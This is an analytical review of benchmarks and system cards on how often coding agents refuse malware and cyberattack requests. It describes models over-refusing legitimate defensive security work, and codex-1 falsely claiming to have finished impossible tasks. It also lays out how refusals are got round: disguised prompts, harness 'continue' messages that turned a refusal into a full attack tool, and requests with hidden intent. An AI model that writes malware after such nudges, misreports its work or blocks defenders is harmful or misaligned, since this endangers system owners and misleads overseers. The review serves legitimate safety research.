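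Guo and colleagues conclude that more capable models write more sophisticated and effective harmful software, but their evidence is thin. Across nine models, the share of requests that ended in accurate malware had a correlation of 0.448 with scores on HumanEval, a standard programming test. With so few models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

That share also depends on both skill and willingness. Inside a harness, DeepSeek-Coder succeeded on 79.4% of the requests and Mistral-7B on 75.3%, both ahead of GPT-4o at 72.5%, because they almost never refused. The success rate on requests a model did not refuse is a fairer measure of its skill. Claude Opus succeeded on all five requests it did not refuse, too few to rank it. Among the other eight models, GPT-4o had the highest rate at 89%, but CodeLlama-13B reached 82%, more than GPT-4's 75%.

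Antivirus products flagged at most 5.6% of any model's answers. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that model-written malware is still far less malicious than human-written malware. But antivirus products can miss new malware that works, so the low detection rate is weak evidence that the programs were harmless.

### The same models with and without a harness

Guo and colleagues ran each model on RedCode-Gen both alone and in a simple harness they designed, which allows a direct test of the harness.

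| Model | Refusal rate, no harness | Refusal rate, harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 98.9% | 96.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.5% | 30.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 61.9% | 56.7% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 40.0% | 38.0% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 30.6% | 19.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 19.4% | 18.1% |
| GPT-4 | 13.8% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 11.3% | 1.3% |

Every model refused less in the harness, and the average refusal rate fell from 42.9% to 30.3%. GPT-3.5 accounts for half of that drop. Without it, the average drop is about 7 percentage points, and the rates for four of the remaining eight models fell by less than 3 points. The harness percentages for Llama-2-7B, CodeLlama-7B and Mistral-7B are consistent with 150 requests rather than 160, so small differences for those models mean little.

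Besides supplying tools, the harness showed the model the judge's score and comments and let it revise its code several times. A model that refused could therefore see that its answer had scored 0 and try again. These extra attempts may explain the lower refusal rates just as well as the tools do.

*Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with newer models. Its benchmark, JAWS-Bench, takes its simplest tasks from RMCBench, and 80 of these are direct requests for malware. The agents worked in an empty folder inside OpenHands, an open-source harness, for up to 100 steps and with no human to consult. A judge model then assessed whether the agent had complied and whether the result was harmful. Its verdicts differed from the team's own labels on three of 100 sampled outputs.

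| Model | Attack success, no harness | Attack success, OpenHands | Compliance, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34.14% | 15.00% | 15.00% |
| o1 | 10.00% | 18.75% | 18.75% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.25% | 26.25% | 28.75% |
| Mistral Large | 32.35% | 57.50% | 60.00% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.75% | 60.00% | 62.50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.42% | 63.75% | 63.75% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.00% | 72.50% | 80.00% |

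Attack success rose in six of the seven models when the harness was added, and the average went from 31.4% to 44.8%. Saha and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold increase, which is the average of the seven models' individual ratios. With 80 requests, every rate should be a multiple of 1.25%, but the no-harness rates for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large are not. Those three models probably answered a different number of requests without the harness, which makes their results less reliable. Rates for the other four models rose by between 6 and 38 percentage points.

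GPT-4.1 is the exception. Its attack success fell with the harness because it often asked a clarifying question, got no reply and wrote no files, not because it refused more. The judge's rules count an empty folder as a refusal. From the logs, Saha and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1 was willing to help in about 35% of cases, almost exactly its attack success rate without a harness. The harness seems to have made GPT-4.1 less likely to finish the task without changing its willingness to help.

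### Refusals that do not last

In a chat, the exchange usually ends when the model refuses. In OpenHands, when a model stopped before finishing the run, the harness sent it a standard message telling it to continue and not to ask for human help. Saha and colleagues describe runs in which the model first refused, then planned again after this message and settled on a supposedly educational program, which it later turned into a full attack tool. This shift from refusal to compliance resembles the self-jailbreaking that Yong and Bach found in reasoning traces.

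Saha and colleagues attribute the reversed refusals to the whole loop of planning, tool use and self-correction. They illustrate this with one GPT-4.1 run and do not report how many refusals were reversed, so it is hard to know how much each part contributes. The standard message alone might account for many of the reversals. Repeating the test in a harness that ends the run after a clear refusal would show how many.

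Results also differ between harnesses. In SWE-agent, another open-source harness, GPT-4.1 complied with 33.75% of the plain requests, compared with 15% in OpenHands, though its unanswered questions probably explain much of that gap. Saha and colleagues present a run in OpenAI's Codex as a third test of GPT-4.1, but according to a footnote the run used GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, so its result cannot show the effect of the harness.

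A harness can also make an agent safer. In RedCode-Exec, OpenCodeInterpreter had more refusals and fewer successful attacks than the other two harnesses, which Guo and colleagues attribute to its hard-coded limits on disk operations. Such limits work whatever the model decides, so their effect is not evidence of how willing the model is to comply.

The cleanest evidence on the effect of instructions comes from a small experiment by Saha and colleagues. They added a paragraph to the harness's instructions telling the agent to check the request and the files for possible harm before starting work, and to refuse if it found any. On tasks set in malicious software projects, compliance fell by roughly 19 to 43 percentage points in GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-70B, but hardly changed in Qwen3-235B. The parameters, tools and tasks stayed the same, so the added wording must have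 caused the drop.

Like Shao and colleagues' experiment with notes in Qwen3-Coder's context, this result shows that text supplied by the harness can greatly change a model's refusal rate without changing its parameters. Safety instructions helped less in RedCode, where Guo and colleagues found that attack success stayed high. Saha and colleagues tested their paragraph only on malicious projects, so their experiment does not show how much legitimate security work the paragraph would block.

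### Intent that is hard to see

JAWS-Bench has another 102 requests for agents working in an empty folder. These cover the same kinds of malware as the plain requests but make the purpose harder to recognise. Average compliance across the seven models was 47.0% on the plain requests and 74.1% on these. Attack success rose from 44.8% to 70.7%. This 26-point increase is about twice the difference between the same models with and without the harness.

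The model and the harness stayed the same, so the requests must account for the difference. Some of the difference may come from the types of malware or the amount of detail, because the two sets of requests do not match one to one. The figure for o1 is also in doubt, because one table gives its attack success rate on the less obvious requests as 64.7% and another as 26.5%. Only the lower figure agrees with the benchmark's averages.

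In the rest of JAWS-Bench, the folder already contains unfinished malicious software, either in one file or spread across a project. Six models have results for all three settings:

| Average of six models | Empty folder | One file | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 56.2% | 77.7% | 84.0% |
| Attack success | 54.3% | 71.2% | 74.1% |
| Harmful code that ran without error | 28.1% | 4.3% | 31.3% |

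In JAWS-Bench, GPT-4.1's compliance rose from 33% in an empty folder to 98% in a folder with one file. Saha and colleagues argue that existing code makes a harmful task look like routine programming. That is plausible, but the effect isn't specific to agents. In RMCBench's original chat tests, models also refused a much smaller share of requests that supplied code than of requests made in words. JAWS-Bench takes its empty-folder and one-file tasks from RMCBench, so there was already a large gap in refusals between these kinds of task before anyone gave them to agents.

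The bottom row shows why a sandbox result cannot replace a refusal rate. The agents complied with more than three quarters of the one-file tasks, yet these tasks would look by far the safest if judged only by how many programs ran. In about half of these attempts, the agent had trouble editing the file at least once, and many of the programs it completed would not start. A program counted as having run if it finished without an error, which does not prove that an attack would have worked on a real target.

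*When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models in OpenHands on about 2,200 cybersecurity requests that never state a harmful aim. The researchers divided cybersecurity into areas and subareas to generate the requests, and a panel of language models confirmed that carrying out each one would still give someone a real harmful capability. How safely the models behaved varied widely between areas, so a benchmark that covers only a few could make a model look much safer or less safe than it is. The abstract doesn't give rates or name the models.

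The study also compared relying on the model to refuse after reading the request with adding a guardrail, a separate check on every step the agent takes. The guardrail caught significantly more harmful tasks but still missed a considerable number. This supports the idea that some harm becomes visible only as the work proceeds. But a check at every step also has many more chances to flag a task than a single decision at the start, even if the harm is no easier to see later.

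Xu and colleagues then tried a less resource-intensive method, which they call a dry run, in which the model imagines its steps and their consequences before executing anything. This recovered a meaningful part of the guardrail's improvement. The same model does the imagining and the acting, so it must already have had some of the knowledge it needed to recognise the harm but failed to use it. Hahm and colleagues' probe is consistent with this, since it detected harmful requests in agents that then carried them out. However, a dry run also tells the model to think about consequences, so it changes both the information available to the model and the instructions the harness gives it.

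A request with no stated harmful aim may also come from a defender, so a low refusal rate on Xu and colleagues' requests is weaker evidence of unsafe behaviour than the same rate on explicit requests for ransomware.

The pattern also appears outside OpenHands. *CIBER* (2026), a benchmark for agents that run code through an interpreter, reports that the agents it tested defended well against explicit threats but systematically failed against implicit ones.

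*ASTRA* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), whose team overlaps with that of the OpenHands study, describes an automated system that searches AI coding assistants for safety failures. According to Xu, the system won Amazon's Nova AI Challenge, a university contest on the security of code models. The search is useful for finding and repairing weaknesses, but it looks for requests that a model handles badly, so its success rate doesn't show how often the model would refuse plain requests. The team also ran no functioning malware, so ASTRA lacks the main advantage of a sandbox test.

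### What these tests can show about training

None of these benchmarks isolates the effect of training, though RedCode comes closest. Guo and colleagues found that, among the agents that used CodeAct, the versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that CodeAct's developers had fine-tuned for agent tasks had the lowest refusal rates. They suggest that this tuning weakened the models' safety. But they compared the tuned models with CodeLlama, not with the same models before tuning. CodeLlama is Llama 2 with extensive further training on code, so the agent tuning is not the only difference. Hahm and colleagues' before-and-after tests on RedCode-Exec are much better evidence, though only about supervised fine-tuning.

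JAWS-Bench includes three models run with reasoning switched on. In OpenHands, o1 complied with 18.75% of the plain requests, Qwen3-235B with 28.75% and DeepSeek-R1 with 63.75%. Llama-3.1-70B, which has no reasoning mode, complied about as often as DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning training therefore predicts little about whether a model will refuse in a harness, as was also true of MalwareBench's chat requests.

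None of the seven main models in JAWS-Bench is a specialised agentic coder like Qwen3-Coder. The Codex run used one, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, which complied with 18 of the 80 plain requests (22.5%). That rate falls between GPT-4.1's rates in OpenHands and SWE-agent. The result does not suggest that agentic coders are unusually willing to write malware, but one model in one harness is far too little evidence to rule it out.

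The OpenHands study tests nine models with the same harness and the same requests, so differences in their results must come from the models themselves. Because it compares only finished models, however, it cannot separate the effect of agentic reinforcement learning from that of the rest of their training.

Testing checkpoints from before and after agentic reinforcement learning would solve that problem, provided that the test includes a harness. This training takes place inside a harness, so a loss of refusals might appear only there. Yang and colleagues found something similar in search agents, which still refused in their replies while their searches became harmful. Researchers could give both checkpoints the same malware requests, once in chat and once in a harness. If the later checkpoint refused less in both settings, the training weakened refusals in general. If it refused less only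 in the harness, the model has learned to keep working whenever it has tools, and a developer who tested it only in chat would see no change.

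## What developers report about their own coding models

Developers have the checkpoints that outside researchers lack, but they mostly publish scores for the finished model, sometimes next to scores for an older or more general model. These scores are still useful because they cover models with far more coding training than those in most academic experiments.

### Qwen's report on Qwen3-Coder-Next

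Qwen included examples of safe behaviour in the fine-tuning data for Qwen3-Coder-Next, but the main evaluation in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* contains no harmful requests, so it does not test whether those examples worked. The evaluation covers software repair, command-line work, competition programming, database queries, general knowledge and mathematics.

According to the same report, Qwen used an older model, the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, as a teacher to produce agent runs for the new model's mid-training, and discarded the runs that failed. If the teacher refused any tasks, those runs were probably discarded too. This hardly matters for ordinary software tasks, but Qwen wants future models to handle vulnerability exploitation and capture-the-flag competitions, in which players break into practice systems. A teacher might well refuse some of those tasks, and keeping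 only successful runs would then remove the refusals from the training data.

In an outside test, Shao and colleagues found that the older model refused 99.4% of the malware requests in RedCode-Gen before they added notes to its context. A competing developer has published a broader set of scores.

### Seven safety tests from a competitor

The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open-weight coding models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. The IQuest team compared two of its largest models with two Qwen coders on seven public benchmarks for safety. The WildGuard classifier labeled each answer as a refusal or not. For the first six benchmarks, the scores below are refusal rates on harmful prompts. The seventh, XSTest, also contains harmless prompts that look harmful, and its score is the share of all prompts that the model handled correctly.

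| Test set (harmful prompts) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Qwen3-Coder-480B | IQuest-40B Instruct | IQuest-40B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (1,483) | 68.0% | 70.5% | 67.5% | 76.7% |
| Do-Not-Answer (939) | 53.7% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 58.6% |
| HarmBench (300) | 47.5% | 94.2% | 57.3% | 94.8% |
| WildGuardTest (780) | 73.9% | 85.0% | 78.1% | 86.8% |
| Do-Anything-Now (300, disguised) | 69.7% | 95.7% | 63.3% | 97.7% |
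| TrustLLM (1,400, disguised) | 70.2% | 88.4% | 65.0% | 86.4% |
| XSTest (accuracy) | 90.6% | 90.1% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Average of the seven | 67.7% | 84.8% | 67.8% | 85.0% |

Qwen3-Coder scores 17 points higher on average than the older Qwen coder, and IQuest's thinking model scores 17 points higher than its instruct model. This suggests that heavy training on agentic code or reasoning does not always weaken refusals.

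Much of the difference comes from prompts disguised to get round refusals. On the two disguised sets combined, Qwen3-Coder refused 90% of prompts and Qwen2.5-Coder 70%, while IQuest's thinking model refused 88% and its instruct model 65%. On BeaverTails and Do-Not-Answer combined, each gap shrinks to about 8 points (70% against 62% in both pairs), and the difference between the two Qwen coders on BeaverTails alone is small enough to be chance. The newer models are much better at resisting well-known disguises, which developers can train against, but only somewhat more likely to refuse an undisguised harmful prompt.

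Refusal rates on these sets also understate how safely the models behave. A model can answer some sensitive questions harmlessly, but each answer that WildGuard labels "not a refusal" still counts against it. This may be why Qwen3-Coder appears more cautious on disguised prompts than on plain ones. XSTest accuracy stayed level in one pair and rose in the other, which is some reassurance that the newer models don't simply refuse everything. But XSTest is a general test, so it provides little evidence of how the models treat a penetration tester.

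The comparison between the Qwen models provides almost no evidence about cause, because the newer one differs in many ways besides having more agentic training. It is fifteen times as large, belongs to a later generation and was trained on different data, probably including different safety data.

### Two IQuest models from one base

IQuest's two models make a better comparison because they share a developer, size and base model. The base model's mid-training already included reasoning problems and agent trajectories. IQuest then trained the instruct model on ordinary instruction data, followed by reinforcement learning aimed at following instructions. It trained the thinking model on reasoning traces, followed by reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning.

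The thinking model refused more on all six sets of harmful prompts, although the experiments of Yong and Bach and of Ren and colleagues suggest that it should refuse less. IQuest reports that the model also developed the kind of persistence that Ren and colleagues blamed for lost refusals. After reinforcement learning, it could recover from its own errors in long tasks, an ability the team found largely absent after standard instruction tuning. Persistence evidently need not weaken refusals, at least when something else in the training supports them.

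The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* doesn't explain why the thinking model refused more often, and it describes no refusal training. It mentions a curriculum that ends with "adversarial examples", which could mean harmful requests or just hard problems. Stronger language models generated much of the training data, so the thinking model may also have learned to refuse from them. It is therefore unclear whether reasoning raised the refusal rate or the thinking data contained more refusals.

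IQuest used reinforcement learning on competition programming problems, with a reward based on the share of tests passed and no KL penalty. Cho and colleagues' argument for why such training should preserve safety depends on that penalty. If the thinking model went through this stage, as seems likely, it ended up with a high refusal rate without the penalty. I would not put much weight on this, because safety data added elsewhere could explain the refusals.

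Skill as an agent also doesn't predict refusals here. Qwen3-Coder refused more than Qwen2.5-Coder and scored higher on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks (37.5% against 5.0%). In IQuest's pair, the thinking model refused more but scored lower, at 30.0% against the instruct model's 52.5%. The two IQuest models were almost equal at fixing real software bugs.

None of the seven sets tests malware requests, so the results may hide a drop in malware refusals. In Shao and colleagues' self-trained coding models, malware refusals fell much further than safety on general harm, so a model could keep most of its BeaverTails score and still become much more likely to write a keylogger.

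IQuest released its base models along with the finished ones, so anyone can send malware requests to both and compare the responses. But it lists no checkpoint between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so outsiders could measure only the combined effect of the two stages.

### OpenAI's malware refusal tests

OpenAI does test its coding models on malware requests. In May 2025 it released codex-1, a version of its reasoning model o3 that it had trained with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. The training taught the model to run tests repeatedly until they passed, which is close to the kind of training that the erosion hypothesis is about. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), codex-1 refused 97% of malware requests in a large synthetic benchmark and 98% in a "golden set" that the company's policy experts had written. (A system card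 is a document in which a developer describes a model's risks and safety tests.)

Later coding models did slightly better on the golden set. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) reports a 100% refusal rate for GPT-5-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports the same rate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which can work on one task over millions of tokens.

These models are among the most heavily trained coding agents with published malware refusal results, and they refuse nearly every request in the test. A model can undergo heavy reinforcement learning on coding and still have a high refusal rate, provided the developer also trains it to refuse.

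The true rate is uncertain because OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in either set. A model could score 98%, rounded to the nearest percentage point, by refusing all but one of about 40 prompts. If the golden set is that small, the improvement from codex-1 to GPT-5-Codex could be a single answer, and a model with a perfect score could still comply with up to 7% of similar requests.

The prompts are also private, so nobody outside the company can judge how blatant they are. Saha and colleagues tested a smaller related model, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, on 80 public malware requests, and it complied with 22.5% of them. The models and requests differ, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that outside testers would also find OpenAI's 100%.

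OpenAI says the synthetic benchmark includes ambiguous and dual-use prompts, but it scores the benchmark by refusal rate and counts a higher rate as better. Either the 97% covers only prompts the model should refuse, or it also credits the model for refusing defenders. The addendum doesn't give the matching figure for legitimate security work that would settle the question. The two later cards report only the golden set.

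### How OpenAI trained the refusals

OpenAI already had policies and training data for refusing harmful requests in ChatGPT, such as requests for guidance on making illegal drugs. In the codex-1 addendum, OpenAI states that these already lead the model to refuse related coding tasks, such as building a website to sell drugs. Six months later, in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card, OpenAI makes the weaker claim that the policies and data "are intended to" have this effect. OpenAI gives no figures to support either claim.

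OpenAI wrote a more detailed malware policy and built a system to generate synthetic prompts, code and whole working environments for training on malware scenarios. It then trained the model to refuse some high-risk requests, to give only background or defensive information in other cases, and to handle dual-use requests without refusing too often. The examples included borderline cases and attempts to get round the policy. OpenAI later used the same approach for GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

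The synthetic environments may be the most important part, because a developer who trains refusals only in chat might end up with a coding agent that, like Yang and colleagues' search agents, refuses in its replies but not in its actions. Training on malware requests that come with files and a configured environment addresses this problem directly. However, OpenAI does not say whether the golden set tests the model with its tools or only in conversation.

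All of these are reasoning models, and OpenAI says it trained them to follow written safety specifications. A model trained this way could use its reasoning trace to check a request against the policy before starting work. That would resemble Yong and Bach's repair of s1.1 and fit the hypothesis that reasoning helps refusal in models trained to reason about harmful requests. But the cards include no results for a version of codex-1 trained without the malware data, so they don't show how much of the 98% came from that data and how much from o3.

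The codex-1 addendum reports one before-and-after result, on a related problem. In early tests, the model often claimed to have finished impossible tasks, such as editing code that did not exist. OpenAI then trained it in environments with missing files and other obstacles, rewarding it for admitting what it could not do and penalising it for claims that did not match its actions. The share of cases in which it correctly reported failure rose from 15% to 85%.

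This result concerns honesty rather than malware, but it shows that agentic reinforcement learning can teach a model to stop before finishing a task when the reward accounts for that outcome. The low starting figure is also consistent with earlier training that favoured finished tasks above everything else, though OpenAI doesn't identify the cause.

### Coding models beside their general relatives

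OpenAI builds each Codex model from a general model, and for some safety tests it reports results for both. It usually calls the coding model "a version of" the general one, which doesn't specify whether the coding training started from the finished general model or from an earlier checkpoint. These comparisons therefore may not show the same model before and after coding training.

OpenAI measured how often codex-1's answers in ordinary conversation contained nothing its policies forbid. The model scored 1 to 4 points below o3 in six of thirteen categories and matched it in the other seven, including both categories on illicit behaviour. Most scores were so close to 100% that the test could show little difference between the models. On a harder version of the test, codex-1's successor, GPT-5-Codex, scored higher than the general GPT-5 reasoning model in seven of eleven categories and lower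 in four. OpenAI attributes the lower scores to noise, which could also explain some of the higher ones.

For GPT-5.2-Codex, in December 2025, OpenAI replaced the malware refusal rate with a broader measure. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports how often each model complied with the company's cybersecurity policy, which covers malware creation, credential theft and attacks that chain several exploits together. The test data did not overlap with the training data. Turned round, the scores give the share of cases in which the model broke the policy:

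| Model | Policy broken, production data | Policy broken, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Thinking (general) | 13.4% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.2-Thinking (general) | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (coding) | 7.9% | 6.1% |

OpenAI describes GPT-5.2-Codex as slightly below GPT-5.2-Thinking, but the coding model broke the policy more than twice as often on production data and almost nine times as often on synthetic data. It still did better than the previous generation's general model. Of the figures OpenAI gives for its coding models, these come closest to supporting the erosion hypothesis, because they concern cyberattacks and compare a coding model with the most similar general model.

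They don't establish it, though. The two models may have had different amounts of safety training, and OpenAI doesn't report how many cases it used. OpenAI also found the model a little less helpful with high-risk dual-use requests, but if it had simply become less cautious, it should have been more helpful with them. Perhaps GPT-5.2-Codex was worse at telling dual-use requests from malicious ones. That explanation is tentative, because the addendum has no numbers for the drop and doesn't name the model used for comparison. It also has no numbers for harmless security requests, where OpenAI reports a minimal loss of helpfulness.

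OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports large differences between related models on a multiple-choice biology test about hands-on laboratory knowledge. GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 8.3% for the next coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI used these questions to measure knowledge, and many may not deserve a refusal. Still, the rate changed substantially between the two Codex releases while the emphasis on agentic coding stayed the same. Changes in safety training are a more natural explanation for this than a steady effect of coding.

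In ordinary conversation, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex scored lower than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in eight of twelve categories of forbidden content. It also resisted disguised harmful prompts less well (93.3% against 96.7%). OpenAI calls the lower scores acceptable because it does not expect people to use the model for general chat. A developer that reasons this way might put less effort into a coding model's general refusals. The model would then score worse on a benchmark like BeaverTails even if reinforcement learning had not weakened its refusals.

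### When the model is not meant to refuse

By February 2026, OpenAI was treating its coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as potentially able to automate serious cyberattacks. Its policy still said that the model itself should help with most security work.

OpenAI sorts requests into three levels. Low-risk dual-use requests have an evident legitimate or educational purpose but could support an attack. High-risk dual-use requests involve work such as complex exploitation or large-scale scanning, without destructive steps. Harmful actions include working malware, credential theft and data theft aimed at other people's systems. The company trained GPT-5.3-Codex to complete dual-use requests and to refuse harmful actions or answer them only in a safe form.

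For the high-risk dual-use level, OpenAI relies on controls outside the model. A two-stage monitor checks prompts, tool calls and outputs, using a reasoning-based classifier to identify dangerous use. Accounts collect strikes, which can lead to expert review. People who often need the high-risk capabilities must verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. OpenAI also sends some high-risk traffic to a less capable model.

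OpenAI designed these controls mainly for long, coordinated campaigns by capable attackers, which it distinguishes from conventional abuse such as phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware. A plain request for a keylogger therefore falls outside the main threat they address, although the model should still refuse requests for working malware meant for someone else's computer.

Under this policy, GPT-5.3-Codex should often comply with requests that never state a harmful aim, like those of Xu and colleagues, because OpenAI trained it to. A low refusal rate on such requests would therefore reflect OpenAI's policy decision. An outside test could also overstate how often the model refuses. A researcher who sends hundreds of attack requests from one account may trigger the monitor, lose access or receive some answers from the weaker model, and the measured rate would then describe OpenAI's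 service more than GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI also ran codex-1 in a container with no internet access and used two monitors to look for malware requests and other forbidden tasks. It presents the 97% and 98% refusal rates as tests of the safety training, so they don't measure what the monitors would have added. By the time of GPT-5.2-Codex, users could choose to give the agent internet access, so preventing misuse depended more on the training and monitoring.

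Once someone has downloaded an open-weight coding model such as Qwen3-Coder or IQuest-Coder, its developers have no second line of defence, so the only refusals left are those the model learned in training.

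## Independent tests of open-weight agentic models

Government institutes, security companies and a competing developer have tested how open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai respond to requests for cyberattacks. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 refused over 90% of requests on at least two sets of harmful prompts, but it refused none of the 13 attack scenarios that a security company gave it.

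### Early tests of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released its large reasoning model R1, and Cisco, an American networking company, tested it on 50 prompts from HarmBench. The prompts covered many kinds of harm besides cybercrime, and Cisco used an automated method to disguise them. It reported an attack success rate of 100%. The result shows that R1 had almost no resistance to a determined user, but it doesn't measure how often R1 refuses plain malware requests. R1 refused 54% of those in MalwareBench.

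Eight months later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*. An updated version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI disguised them with a well-known technique, compared with 8% for the American models in the same test. This figure also measures resistance to disguised requests. Neither evaluation provides much evidence about agentic coders, because R1 was trained mainly for reasoning rather than for long runs with tools.

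### Requests that state a malicious purpose

Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, both overall and at software engineering and cyber tasks. If training for these tasks usually made models stop refusing harmful requests, GLM-5.2 would likely show the effect.

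CAISI sent the model 30 single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, including planning attacks, writing exploits, committing sabotage and evading common defences. CAISI stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose in every request because many cyber tasks are dual-use, and a stated purpose removes most of the doubt about whether the model should refuse.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known ways of disguising the requests on each model and kept the most effective one. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and its answers tended to contain less relevant detail than before. CAISI judged it potentially more resistant to disguised requests than the other Chinese open-weight models in the comparison, which included versions of DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. CAISI ran all of these models on its own servers, so no hosting company's filter could have inflated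 the refusal rates.

Automatic graders counted only "fully compliant" answers as compliance, so the remaining answers could include partly helpful ones as well as refusals. CAISI partly addressed this by separately measuring detail, counting the relevant keywords in each answer. The set is also small, so each request accounts for more than three percentage points of the compliance rate.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, also refuses requests that state a malicious purpose, according to tests by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the released model refused a direct malicious request. Its refusal rate was above 90% on at least two of three sets of harmful requests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking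 abilities* describes that rate as on par with Anthropic's own models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was arguing that GLM-5.3 is dangerous, so it had no reason to exaggerate how often the model refuses.

GLM-5.2 was less cautious about biology, answering sensitive questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models. If coding training had weakened refusals in general, it should have weakened them for cyber requests too, so the difference suggests that Z.ai's choice of safety examples was the cause. But CAISI describes the biology questions only as sensitive, and if they stated no harmful aim, that could also explain why the model answered more of them.

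### Attack tasks in a harness

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 as an agent on ten tasks from ExploitBench. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from recent security flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In each task, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI recorded how many messages the model completed before a refusal or a block ended its work, up to a limit of 300.

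GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with offensive work when the request is not framed as openly malicious. Ten tasks are too few to show that it would never refuse such work, because a model that refused a quarter of similar tasks would still have about a 6% chance of accepting all ten.

Other testers reported similar results. SaferAI, a French non-profit, reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI had to leave one benchmark unfinished. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short cyber tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards largely did not hinder this testing.

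DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's short tasks, but inconsistently across attempts. Most of these tasks involved reverse engineering, which means taking a program apart to learn how it works. Defenders do this when they analyse malware, and Campbell and colleagues found that older models refused legitimate malware analysis far more often than other defensive work. Some of DeepSeek's refusals may therefore have been mistakes.

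Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly assessed the model and found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or to attack a simulated corporate network.

The 13 scenarios that GLM-5.3 accepted came from the AI security company Irregular. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes how the company uses new simulated networks to recreate the decisions and constraints that attackers faced in real incidents. Some networks include monitoring tools and simulated employees who respond to attempts to deceive them. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models cannot learn them in training.

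Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* reports that Irregular tested the official release of GLM-5.3 and that the model completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once. In those runs, it moved from one compromised application to other machines on the network, fixed its own scripts when they failed, and extracted the target data.

### Capability tests and refusal tests

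Nearly all the tests with zero refusals are capability tests, which measure how much a model can do. Their designers want the model to try every task, because a refusal hides its skill. AISI allowed five attempts at each short task. In its capability tests, CAISI ran American models with their external safeguards switched off to reduce refusals.

A refusal test measures which requests a model declines. It has to control what each request reveals about its purpose and include legitimate requests for comparison. CAISI controlled what its 30 malicious requests revealed but included no legitimate ones. Irregular designed CyScenarioBench to measure planning and persistence, and the failures it describes include losing track of context, choosing the wrong path and troubleshooting badly, but not refusal.

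Differences in scores on these capability tests reflect skill rather than willingness, because the models' safeguards barely interfered. Kimi K3 attempted the ExploitBench tasks freely but never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome. The strongest models managed this in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. On AISI's 32-step simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11.

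*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (Irregular, 2026) reports that the model completed no CyScenarioBench scenarios. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 is the first open-weight model in Irregular's tests to complete one. GLM-5.3 later completed three. GLM-5.2 had often finished the early stages of an attack before getting stuck, so it was already willing to try, and the later models' greater success does not show that they were less cautious.

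Zero refusals may be the right result, because security professionals practise on simulated networks and study known browser flaws, and a model that recognised a permitted exercise should help. An ExploitBench task, which comes with a deliberately vulnerable program and its official patch, looks much like research. Irregular does not state in its description of CyScenarioBench whether the prompts include permission to attack. If they do, GLM-5.3 may have been right to comply. If they give no purpose at all, the result shows that the model helps with attacks by default.

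### Why GLM's refusal rates differ so much

| Model | Task | Setting | Purpose given to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 30 requests for help with cyberattacks | Single message | Malicious or unauthorised | Refused most |
| GLM-5.2 | 10 browser exploits | Harness | Not openly malicious | Refused none |
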